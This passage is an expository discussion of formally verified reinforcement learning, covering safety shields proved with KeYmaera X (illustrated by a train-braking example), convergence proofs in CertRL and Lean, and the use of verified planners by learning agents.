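The proof behind a shield can be short. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before a point $e$. At position $x$ and speed $v$, the controller can brake at rate $B$ or accelerate at rate $A$, and it chooses again after at most $T$ seconds. It may accelerate only if

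$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

that is, if the train could accelerate for the full $T$ seconds and still brake in time. With $v = 20$ metres per second, $A = B = 1$ and $T = 1$, the train needs 241 metres of free track to accelerate. If only 230 metres remain, the shield applies the brakes, which stop the train within 200.

The safety proof uses the invariant $x + v^2/2B \le e$. If this inequality holds now, it still holds after either permitted action, so it holds forever. KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for physical systems, can check this argument. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer used such proofs to constrain reinforcement learning.

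Unlike a convergence theorem, this guarantee applies from the first second and to any learner, however badly trained, provided that the model of the train is right. The shield prevents accidents but doesn't ensure that the train will ever reach a station, since a train that always brakes also satisfies the guarantee.

Vajjha and colleagues, including Fulton, planned an end-to-end proof that a constrained learner converges safely. The proof would combine CertRL with Fulton and Platzer's approach and with VeriPhy, a tool chain that turns verified models into verified control programs. No published work appears to have completed this plan. Feng and colleagues have since extended shielding so that the shield becomes more permissive as the agent measures quantities such as the real braking rate. Their theorems cover safety but not convergence.

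Part of the connection looks easy. In CertRL each state has its own set of actions, so a shield that removes some of them leaves an ordinary MDP as long as every state keeps at least one action. The value iteration theorem then applies unchanged, and the optimum is the best safe policy. Zhang's MDPs must have the same actions in every state, but if the shield replaces an unsafe action with braking, one can treat the two as actions with identical effects. A shield with memory also fits if the state includes that memory, and the 2017 paper gives the learner this combined state.

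Other parts are harder. The train has continuous positions and speeds, while the convergence theorems for learning apply to finite tables. A shield that becomes more permissive during learning also changes the transition probabilities, but the Lean theorem requires these to stay fixed. Q-learning still has to reach every state-action pair again and again, so a train that may only move forward would need a way back to the start.

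### The case for the proofs

Vajjha and colleagues call convergence the primary correctness property of a reinforcement learning algorithm. A good argument for this view is that more training cannot repair an algorithm that would settle on the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Sampling targets for state values instead of action values causes this kind of bias, and so does a table that merges two states. Neither fault may be obvious in a short test. Chen and colleagues say that early convergence theory offers limited guidance on how much data an algorithm needs. The two positions are compatible, because whether a method is sound is a separate question from how much data it needs.

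A formal proof must also state every assumption. The 2016 proof for average-reward learning relied on the unstated assumption that the environment has no randomness, and readers had no list of hypotheses in which to notice the omission. In Lean, an engineer can check in an afternoon whether a given robot meets each hypothesis of the Q-learning theorem, though often it won't meet them all.

The libraries can also be used to prove other theorems. Zhang arranged the Lean code to mirror Mathlib so that parts of it can move there. These parts include proofs of the existence of stationary distributions, the mixing of finite Markov chains and the supermartingale theorem, none of which is specific to reinforcement learning. Someone proving convergence for another algorithm of the same form can reuse them and supply mainly a Lyapunov function and the bounds on the update. They would also shorten a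 proof of a finite-sample bound.

The verified planners are the most useful to a user today, because their guarantees hold for an answer the program has returned. A learning agent can also use them. In the repaired example, suppose the agent knows everything except the probability that "go" succeeds. It tries "go" 100 times and gives the fraction of successes to a verified planner. The planner's theorem guarantees that it returns the right action in A if at least 22 attempts succeed. If the true probability is 0.5, an elementary calculation shows that the chance of fewer successes is below one in a hundred million.
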